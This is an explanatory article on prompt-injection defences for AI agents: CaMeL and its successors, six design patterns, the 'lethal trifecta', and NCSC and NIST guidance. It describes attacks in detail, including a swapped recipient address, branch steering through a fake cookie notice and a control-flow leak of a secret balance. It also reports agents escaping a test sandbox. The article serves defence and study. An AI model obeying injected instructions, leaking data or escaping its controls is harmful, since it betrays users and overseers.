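Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit that concerns safety itself. In the proof's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. A program must never perform one forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

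In principle, the gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe. But no set of rules can certify all the safe programs without also certifying some unsafe ones. For example, one program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since the eighteenth century. Pérez-Acle ran the program on every even number up to about two million and the safe stayed shut, but a larger number could still open it.

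Proving a single conjecture would settle the question for only one program. The general result follows from Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. An assistant can write a program that runs another program and opens the safe when that one stops. The new program is safe only if the other one never stops, so a method for certifying all safe programs would also identify every program that never stops.

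Here the statement that lacks a proof is "this program is safe", which is what the gatekeeper has to establish. The practical consequence is nearly the opposite of Vassilev's. A gatekeeper that runs only the programs it can prove safe never lets a dangerous one through, but it also rejects some harmless ones. The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel, works this way.

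The harmless programs that such a gatekeeper rejects may also be uncommon in ordinary use. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. These figures exclude programs whose safety could not be determined. An attacker can defeat any fixed limit by writing a program that waits until after the limit to do something unsafe.

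The result is limited in how it applies to prompt injection because it concerns rules about what a program does. A program that forwards a file does the same thing whether the user or an attacker asked for it.

### Advice that needs no theorem

NIST reports that Vassilev recommends having red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails against the ones they find, and designing systems to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. The proof does not address costs or show attackers how to find a prompt that works.

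Adaptive attackers have often beaten published defences, which is already a strong reason to test constantly. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, add that one working attack proves that a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is secure. More capable attacking models find flaws sooner, but they don't remove this limit. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents combined several unknown flaws to escape from a test environment that the company had tested and validated, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

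Updating guardrails has the same weakness as adding to a list of blocked phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their prompts. Vassilev writes only that updating "may be effective".

A guardrail with a narrow task can do much better than the general conclusion suggests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the output filter let no secrets through.

Of the three recommendations, limiting the damage is the most useful against indirect injection, because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

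## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived model can do

CaMeL is a design for AI agents that limits the damage from a prompt injection without having to recognise the injection. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Edoardo Debenedetti, the first author, had also led work on the AgentDojo test environment. David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design.

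CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", extends the "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never reads the untrusted text and can only refer to it, for instance by telling ordinary software to show the user "email summary 1".

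### One request, step by step

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes.

The privileged model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which in simplified form might be:

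```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the notes and tags them with their sources and readers. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, these tags record where a value came from and who may read it. They are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
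2. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a document name. The program can insist on a fixed format, such as a valid email address. Both answers inherit the tags of the notes.
3. It fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.
4. Before it sends the email, it runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool call and the tags on its inputs, then allows or denies the call. A policy might allow the email if the recipient is a known contact who may read the document. If not, the assistant can ask the user.

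As with a parameterised query, the command is complete before any untrusted text arrives, and the text can only fill in values. But here a model has to read the notes to find those values, and an attacker can deceive that model.

### When the notes contain an injection

Suppose an attacker has managed to add a sentence to the notes. The result depends on what the sentence is meant to change:

| Attacker's aim | With two models but no policies | With CaMeL's policies |
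|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant email all the user's files to a stranger | Fails, because no line of the program does this | Fails for the same reason |
| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | The attacker gets the document | The interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |
| Replace the name of the document | Bob gets the wrong document | The interpreter intervenes only if Bob may not read that document |

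The false address results from a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in Willison's original pattern. The privileged model chose the right action, but the attacker supplied one of the action's inputs.

CaMeL does not detect that the address is false. Bob's real address would come from the same notes and have the same tags, so the policy has to rely on something else, such as the user's contacts. If Bob is a new contact, the user gets the same question whether or not anyone has tampered with the notes.

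### Results on AgentDojo

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, and a revised version raised this to 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two models in each of AgentDojo's four settings:

| Setting | Attacks per model | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, o4-mini | Successful attacks |
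|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 52.8% | 0 | 62.5% | 1 |
| Workspace | 574 | 53.8% | 0 | 81.4% | 0 |
| Slack | 105 | 48.6% | 0 | 68.6% | 0 |
| Travel | 140 | 1.4% | 0 | 74.3% | 0 |

Only one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. How many tasks CaMeL completed depended heavily on which model wrote the programs. With Gemini it completed almost none of the travel tasks, but with o4-mini it completed about three quarters of them, so the design does not rule those tasks out.

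CaMeL also increases token use. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured token use for several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence, the largest increase among the defences measured.

Other researchers have found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released software to its own test set-up. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The adaptation may account for some of the difference from the original figures.

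CaMeL's policies may account for more of the drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on and off. With the policies on, it completed 18 of 48 attempts with each of two models, about half as many as with the policies off.

Garby and colleagues also examined how much of the security came from the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's program would never include. The fixed program stops nearly all of those attacks by itself. In the other 47, the program already contained the action the attacker wanted, such as a payment. With the policies off, three of 141 attacks of this second kind succeeded with one of the models. The policies therefore made the system much less useful while stopping only a few attacks in this test, but an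 attacker who knew the design would concentrate on tasks where the program already contains the action they want.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines two guarantees that CaMeL provides. First, untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program, though it can affect which of the branches already written by the privileged model runs. Second, the interpreter checks the inputs of every tool call against the policies. Rewording an injection does not help an attacker bypass either guarantee, whereas it has defeated most filters and trained models.

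Both promises depend on the user's request being trustworthy. If a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the privileged model reads it and may write a program that carries out the attacker's instructions.

Neither promise covers the accuracy of what the quarantined model writes. An injection in a calendar can change the text of a schedule that an assistant emails to the user's boss, even though the email goes to the right person. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, point out that a summary could also repeat an attacker's instruction to the reader, who might then forward a confidential file by hand. They suggest checking the output with another model, but that check would have the weaknesses of a filter.

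Users' legitimate requests can also give an attacker control. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill as a document instructs. If an attacker has replaced the document, the payment is fraudulent, even though the agent has done what the user asked. According to Garby and colleagues, this was one of only two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and its designers consider it outside the system's scope. The other was a scoring error triggered by the agent quoting a hotel review. In another task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Without policies, CaMeL's privileged model twice wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so the attacker could choose any action.

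#### Side channels

Information can also leak without appearing in any value the interpreter has tagged as secret. If a program requests a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the owner of the page can learn the number by counting the requests. Tallam and Miller give this example and add that error messages and running times can also leak information.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in CaMeL's tracking. It occurs in programs like this one, which handles a customer's secret bank balance:

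```
rich = True
check = True
if balance > limit: check = False
if check: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider", "Hello")
```

When the balance is above the limit, the third line changes `check`, and the interpreter tags it as secret because the change depended on the balance. The fourth line then does nothing, so the interpreter never tags `rich`. Nothing in the last line is tagged as secret, so the policy allows the email. No email goes out when the balance is lower, so the outsider who receives one learns that the balance is above the limit.

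Each run reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but repeated runs can reveal a whole secret. CaMeL allows repeated runs because software outside the interpreter lets the privileged model try again after a failure. An attacker who can only plant text in a document does not write the program, so this leak requires the privileged model to produce the leaking code by itself or a user to paste in a malicious request.

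#### Policies and approvals

Someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. A policy that trusts every address inside a company will allow an email to the wrong colleague. Large organisations may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect the policies for those tools to become inconsistent.

Strict policies make the assistant ask for approval more often, and users may tire of this and start to approve everything. Debenedetti and colleagues list this fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when tired from jet lag. Tallam and Miller propose requiring approval only for changes and outside communication, not for reading harmless data. Users would then get fewer requests, but the remaining ones would still depend on their attention.

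### Six design patterns

An organisation may not need all of CaMeL's machinery. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action. Each makes the agent less flexible:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still affect |
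|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that are not on the list, and any reasoning about results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan in response to what it finds | The content of planned actions, such as the body of an email |
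| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents and short answers | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Plans that depend on what the text says | The values the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Actions nobody anticipated when the program was written | The values in the program, within any policies |
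| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that might have improved the answer | The action chosen before the deletion |

For CV screening, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce or the dual LLM pattern. If a separate model scores each CV, hidden text in one CV can still raise that candidate's score, but it cannot affect how the other CVs are read. The experiments by Baxi and colleagues lacked this protection because one model ranked all ten CVs together.

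How much a pattern limits an agent depends on the task. An email assistant rarely needs a stranger's message to determine its next action, so planning before it reads the message limits it little. An agent that answers questions from a database is limited more, because it can no longer run another query based on the results it gets.

The limits on answers also have to be strict enough to keep out an attacker's instructions. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as their paper, wonders whether that is safe, since an attacker could choose a function name that is an instruction to delete files.

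### Two simpler rules

In a discussion on X, Willison and Baibhav Bista concluded that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C endorses this rule. A stranger who emails an employee cannot search the employee's files, so a model that has read the stranger's email should not be able to either.

Under this rule, an attacker using EchoLeak would have had nothing to steal. But after reading one newsletter, an assistant could no longer look up a file or write to a colleague. If a prompt contains text from several people, the rule, read strictly, limits the model to the access they all share.

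CaMeL avoids much of this loss by dividing the work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model reads only the user's request, so it can keep its tools.

Willison's other rule concerns the theft of data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
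- a way to communicate with the outside world

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, read untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and be able to send the data out. Users can create this combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, each of which may be safe alone. A single tool that connected agents to GitHub, a code-sharing site, provided all three capabilities by letting them read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

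This rule is easier to apply than the first because it requires only a list of what the agent can do. However, it is easy to overlook a way for data to leave, as Microsoft did with the images in Copilot's answers. The rule also covers only data theft. An attacker can make an agent delete files or pay a false bill without receiving any data, as long as the agent reads untrusted text and has the relevant tool.

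### Successors

Several groups have tried to repair CaMeL's weaknesses or make it more useful. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a new programming language, and used the Lean proof assistant to verify that its tracking has no leaks of the kind they found in CaMeL. The proof does not rule out leaks through a program's running time or through whether it finishes. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved a payment that the user had told the agent to make according to a file. Randori's planning model can mark untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use, which makes such tasks possible but also lets these attacks through.

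In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou and colleagues move some checks to before the program runs. CaMeL detects a violation only when it reaches the forbidden tool call, perhaps after a long and expensive series of steps. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path it could take and checks the map. It can also enforce rules about the whole task, for example that an agent must close every security incident it opens. If a check fails, the privileged model gets a description of the offending path and can rewrite the program. Because the map simplifies loops, the system sometimes rejects a safe program.

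A separate problem arises when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the applicant database reached the coordinating agent as untrusted data. That agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trustworthy and added an email to the attacker.

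Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. In tests with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a copy of CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so its results do not test CaMeL's security.

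On 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and multi-CaMeL increased that loss by less than one point. Better models seem to write better programs, so the loss from this kind of defence may continue to shrink.

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks where data came from but plans one action at a time, hiding untrusted results from the planning model. Its designers report only a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. GAAP, described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), performed about as well on AgentDojo as an unprotected agent. That test assumed that the user approved every disclosure of data, so it did not measure how useful GAAP is when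 a careful user refuses some.

The published results for these designs come from benchmarks, which are weak evidence of how well the designs work in everyday use. The designs have attracted some commercial interest. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's authors, now works at AI Sequrity Company and contributed to multi-CaMeL. But companies continue to release agents with broad access. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes one about ChatGPT Work, a "very powerful" product that OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026.

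### Agents that need to change their plans

CaMeL has to write its program before it sees the data it will work on. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it unsuitable for many general-purpose agents. A missing piece of software or an outdated service can break a fixed plan even without an attack. An agent debugging a program cannot list in advance which files it will need to read, change or run.

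Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), so a defence that failed all six would lose only about six percentage points. *AgentDyn* adds 60 longer tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. An agent that ignores every instruction in outside content cannot finish them. CaMeL's usefulness dropped sharply on this test, to 0% according to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*.

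One response is to write plans that cover more possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model never receives the screen's contents, so its program has to include alternatives for whatever might appear there. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

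With so many branches, an attacker can do more by influencing which one runs. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their attacks, which adds no action to the program, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already contains an instruction to close such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website.

A company might prefer a filter that leaves the agent free to replan. In a November 2026 test, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to find and remove injected instructions. On newly written cases, the results were:

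| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

PromptArmor appears to offer the better trade-off here, but all these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases and a difference of two successful attacks between the defences. PromptArmor also depends on a model recognising the injection, and adaptive attackers have usually beaten defences of this kind. It may suit an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse, while CaMeL's restrictions are easier to justify for an agent that makes payments.

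Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. Xiang and colleagues would instead let agents change their plans under the supervision of a model, which sees only a short, structured description of each change and never the web page or email that prompted it. This gives an attacker less room to manipulate the supervising model, but it replaces CaMeL's guarantee with a model's decision.

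They would leave ambiguous cases to people. If a website tells a coding agent to install a package that seems relevant to the task, tracking the advice's source shows that it is untrusted, but not whether the package is safe. Programmers who find such advice online face the same question, and often install the package without checking.

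## What NIST and the NCSC tell organisations to do

Many organisations buy an agent or build one on someone else's model, so they may never be able to choose a design like CaMeL. They can still limit what the agent can reach, monitor what it does and stop it. Most of the advice on agents that the NCSC and NIST published in 2026 covers these controls. The NCSC has given organisations a list of measures to apply now, while NIST's work on agents is mostly drafts, blog posts and requests for comment.

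### The NCSC's advice

In a May 2026 post, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC advised organisations to start with small, low-risk tasks and to give an agent the least access it needs for as short a time as possible. It also recommended temporary credentials (passwords, keys and other secrets that let software into a system). It said that before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should decide who is responsible for it and give those people the power and the incentive to intervene. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

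Australia's national cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) the same month. It wrote the guidance with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. ASD's ACSC warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of LLMs. For example, an agent that monitors email may read malicious prompts in phishing messages. It also advises organisations to consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping a repetitive process that has little value. The NCSC's August advice, by contrast, starts with how much autonomy an agent needs.

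The NCSC published that advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. It is mainly for organisations that use highly autonomous agents. The same controls limit the damage whether an attacker has hijacked an agent through prompt injection or the agent has misread its instructions.

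According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an organisation should decide how much autonomy the agent needs and then carry out threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong. The organisation should write down what the agent may do and any "red lines" it must not cross, then consider the agent's instructions and every service the agent can reach, directly or indirectly.

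The agent's instructions should specify when to stop and ask a person. On long tasks, software may compress earlier text to fit the model's context window and lose an important restriction, so the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions. But it tells organisations "do not rely on prompting alone", and it gives the same warning about safeguards built into the model.

The NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox, an environment that controls which files, programs and networks they can reach. Agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox itself, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks. Network access should be closed by default, with only the necessary connections open. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. The last column shows what each level would mean for data theft:

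| Level | What the agent can reach | How data could still leave over the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on the internet | To any address |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Through an approved service that passes data on |
| 3 | Only the service that runs the model | To the model's provider |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which also contains the model | By no permitted route |

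An approved list protects data only if no service on it will forward that data to an attacker. In EchoLeak, the data left through a Teams service on an approved list. This is a counterexample to Heaton, a technology consultant, who argues that level 2 stops an agent from leaking what it reads.

Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's, and only the permissions its task requires. The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, software that sits between the agent and other services, to add credentials to the agent's requests. The agent then never receives the credentials, so an injection cannot make it reveal them.

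The NCSC distinguishes between agents whose actions a person approves beforehand, agents that people monitor and can stop, and agents with no human review. It recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses, with named people responsible. Logs should record what the agent read and did, along with its network traffic, and where possible nobody should be able to alter them. The organisation must also be able to "pull the plug" immediately. That may require cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model, because stopping one program may not be enough. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are available to intervene.

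### NIST's drafts and its work on agent identity

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a general list of security outcomes, such as controlling access and detecting unusual activity. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which applies the framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Prompt injection falls mainly under the first. The profile can help a company fit AI into its existing security work, but the company still has to decide how to achieve the outcomes for a particular agent.

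In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents and named indirect prompt injection among the risks. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, replied in March that identity systems cannot yet provide answers as detailed as agents and their users expect.

NIST had by then started a project on this problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards could work for agents. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, this concept paper covers preventing prompt injection. NIST took comments from 5 February to 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The concept paper is a draft describing a possible project, so it sets no requirements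 for organisations.

The project has since produced two blog posts. The first, NIST's *Back to the Future* by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo (27 August), describes mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. Users share their passwords with agents, so records cannot show whether the user or the agent acted. They run agents under their own accounts on their own computers, which gives the agents access to everything the users can reach. Developers give agents keys that last for months and leave those keys in configuration files and logs.

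Many of these keys work for anyone who presents them. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend credentials that expire quickly and cover only a specific task. They also recommend Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties an access token (a digital pass, unrelated to the tokens of text an LLM reads) to a secret cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens on 15 September, so this part of the advice is no longer a draft.

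These measures protect credentials from theft, but a hijacked agent still holds its own valid credentials and can use them for the attacker. One reader made a similar point, commenting on the post that permissions limit what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. This is the confused deputy problem again, because a file server can use a distinct identity to determine which agent requested a document, but not whether the user or an attacker's email prompted the request.

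Fisher and Galluzzo are also more cautious than the NCSC about human approval, because of the same fatigue that CaMeL's designers warned about. They compare it with a known attack in which criminals send a user so many login requests that the user eventually accepts one. An agent may also ask the user for a password during a task, then use it to impersonate them. They mention a "flight plan" of approved actions as a possible remedy that would reduce interruptions.

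The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Fisher and Galluzzo had said it would cover principles for designing agent identity systems that last. NIST also plans an online resource hub and formal publications.

### An email agent under these controls

Suppose a company has an agent that reads a shared mailbox, looks up order documents and replies to customers. An attacker sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to find the full customer list and send it to the attacker. The agencies' controls act at different stages:

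| Stage of the attack | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the prompt | Limits on which messages the agent reads | This agent's job requires it to read mail from strangers |
| The model follows the hidden text | Built-in safeguards, a classifier and clear instructions | The attacker finds wording that gets through |
| The agent looks for the customer list | A separate identity with access only to order documents | The attacker asks for other customers' orders instead |
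| The agent sends the data | A closed network and approval of outgoing mail | An employee approves the message without checking it |
| The attacker tries to use the agent's credentials | Short-lived credentials that the agent never sees | The attacker keeps steering the agent, which still has access |
| The attack continues | Monitoring, protected logs and a way to halt the agent | Data that has already left cannot be recovered |

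Threat modelling comes before all of this. It should show that the agent doesn't need to read the customer list, so the company can remove that access before any attack. The third stage then fails even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions.

Restricting network access gives only partial protection at the fourth stage, because the agent still needs to reach the company's mail server, which will deliver a message to anyone. A list of approved destinations would stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's website, but not from emailing it to the attacker.

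The company also needs to check the message. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends explicit human approval before an agent sends external emails or deletes data. But replies to strangers are routine in this mailbox, and an employee who approves hundreds of them may miss the one with the wrong attachment. Ordinary software could instead compare the recipient's address with the address on each order and block any email that would send one customer's documents to another. Employees would then review only the exceptions, such as a customer who writes from a new address.

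The Isle of Man's agency also suggests training staff to recognise phrases such as "ignore instructions". This could help someone about to paste suspicious text into a chatbot, but it wouldn't help in this case, because the text is invisible and the agent reads the email before any employee does.

If an attacker steals a credential, a short lifetime limits how long they can use it. A credential stolen at a random point has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is about six months if it lasts a year and 30 minutes if it lasts an hour. The sandbox matters most if the agent can run code, because sandboxing can keep a malicious program away from the company's other computers.

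Logs and a halt switch usually come too late to stop the agent from sending the first document, but the switch can stop it from sending more. The logs let an investigator find the email responsible and check whether other mailboxes received it. The attacker may tell the agent to delete the evidence, so the company should keep the logs where the agent cannot change them.

### Whether an injected agent causes a "control incident"

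Once the company has found the leak, it has to classify it. The leak does not seem to be an "SI control incident" under the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, because that term excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source".

In a footnote, the agencies classify actions an agent takes because of a prompt injection as "instructed actions" and do not treat them as the "primary cause" of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor.

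A second footnote cites NIST's existing definition of a "cybersecurity incident" as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It also covers actual or imminent violations of security policies. The theft of a customer list clearly qualifies. The agencies do not explicitly classify prompt injection this way, but it fits the definition, and organisations already have procedures for such incidents. For US federal agencies, the definition is also part of federal law.

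The classification therefore concerns an incident's cause, not its severity. In a control incident, the developer has to find out why its agent exceeded its task when nobody told it to. After an injection, investigators look for the attacker's text, the route it took and anyone else who received it. The practices help in both cases and include limiting an agent's access, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway and being able to stop it quickly. The agencies also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses.

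Some cases fall between the two categories. For example, an injected email might tell an agent to send out a file. If a network control blocks the transfer and the agent breaks into another system to get round it, the break-in could count as a control incident because no one directed it, even though the injection started the chain. The phrase "primary cause" seems to allow this reading. An agent might also follow an injection quoted as an example in a security article. The article's author is not an adversary, so the agent's action could also be a control incident if it is serious enough.

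Investigators may not know at first which kind of incident they have, so a company should preserve the prompt and the logs before classifying it. The definition also affects statistics. If organisations start reporting control incidents, a low total will not show how often attackers hijack agents.

### The agencies' words on severity

The NCSC and NIST both take prompt injection seriously, but neither rates it "critical" in its main assessments of the attack. In its strongest statements, the NCSC calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and says prompt injection "may be worse" than SQL injection. NIST's strongest statement is that models are "highly vulnerable" to direct injection. In the August post on identity, Fisher and Galluzzo write that "model-only" guardrails are not yet fully equipped to handle the security problems of agents.

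Some individual flaws do get a "critical" rating, as EchoLeak did from Microsoft. The same attack on an assistant with no access to private data or tools might cause only a bad summary.

Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's list, where it is LLM01 of ten risks, comes from an industry body and not from a government.

### Guidance, standards and law

None of the official advice on agents creates a new legal duty for a private company. Its status in December 2026 is as follows:

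| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Draft |
| NIST's request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Closed to comments |
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | February 2026 | Draft, closed to comments |
| NCSC post on agentic AI | May 2026 | Voluntary guidance |
| Joint guidance led by ASD's ACSC | May 2026 | Voluntary guidance |
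| NCSC advice on agentic AI | August 2026 | Voluntary and interim |
| NIST's posts on agent identity | August and October 2026 | Blog posts |
| NIST's guidelines on access tokens | September 2026 | Final |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Voluntary, version 1.0 |

A technical standard is more formal than guidance because it sets requirements that someone can check a product or an organisation against. David C's December 2025 post refers to ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification of baseline security requirements for AI systems. The NCSC's May 2026 post refers to EN 304 223, the European Standard developed from it. ETSI's own committees can approve a technical specification, but a European Standard also goes through national standards bodies. Adopting either is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. For example, a buyer could require an email agent to comply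 with EN 304 223 before purchasing it.

Existing law applies to an agent whatever guidance the company has adopted. In *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that agents may process regulated data without logging or approval, which complicates compliance with the GDPR (Europe's data protection law) and HIPAA (the US law on health information). It also names PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, which companies follow because their contracts require it.

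The UK GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. If the email agent leaks the customer list, the company generally has to notify the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These duties apply even though the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. An investigator could reasonably ask why the agent had access to the list after such a public warning.
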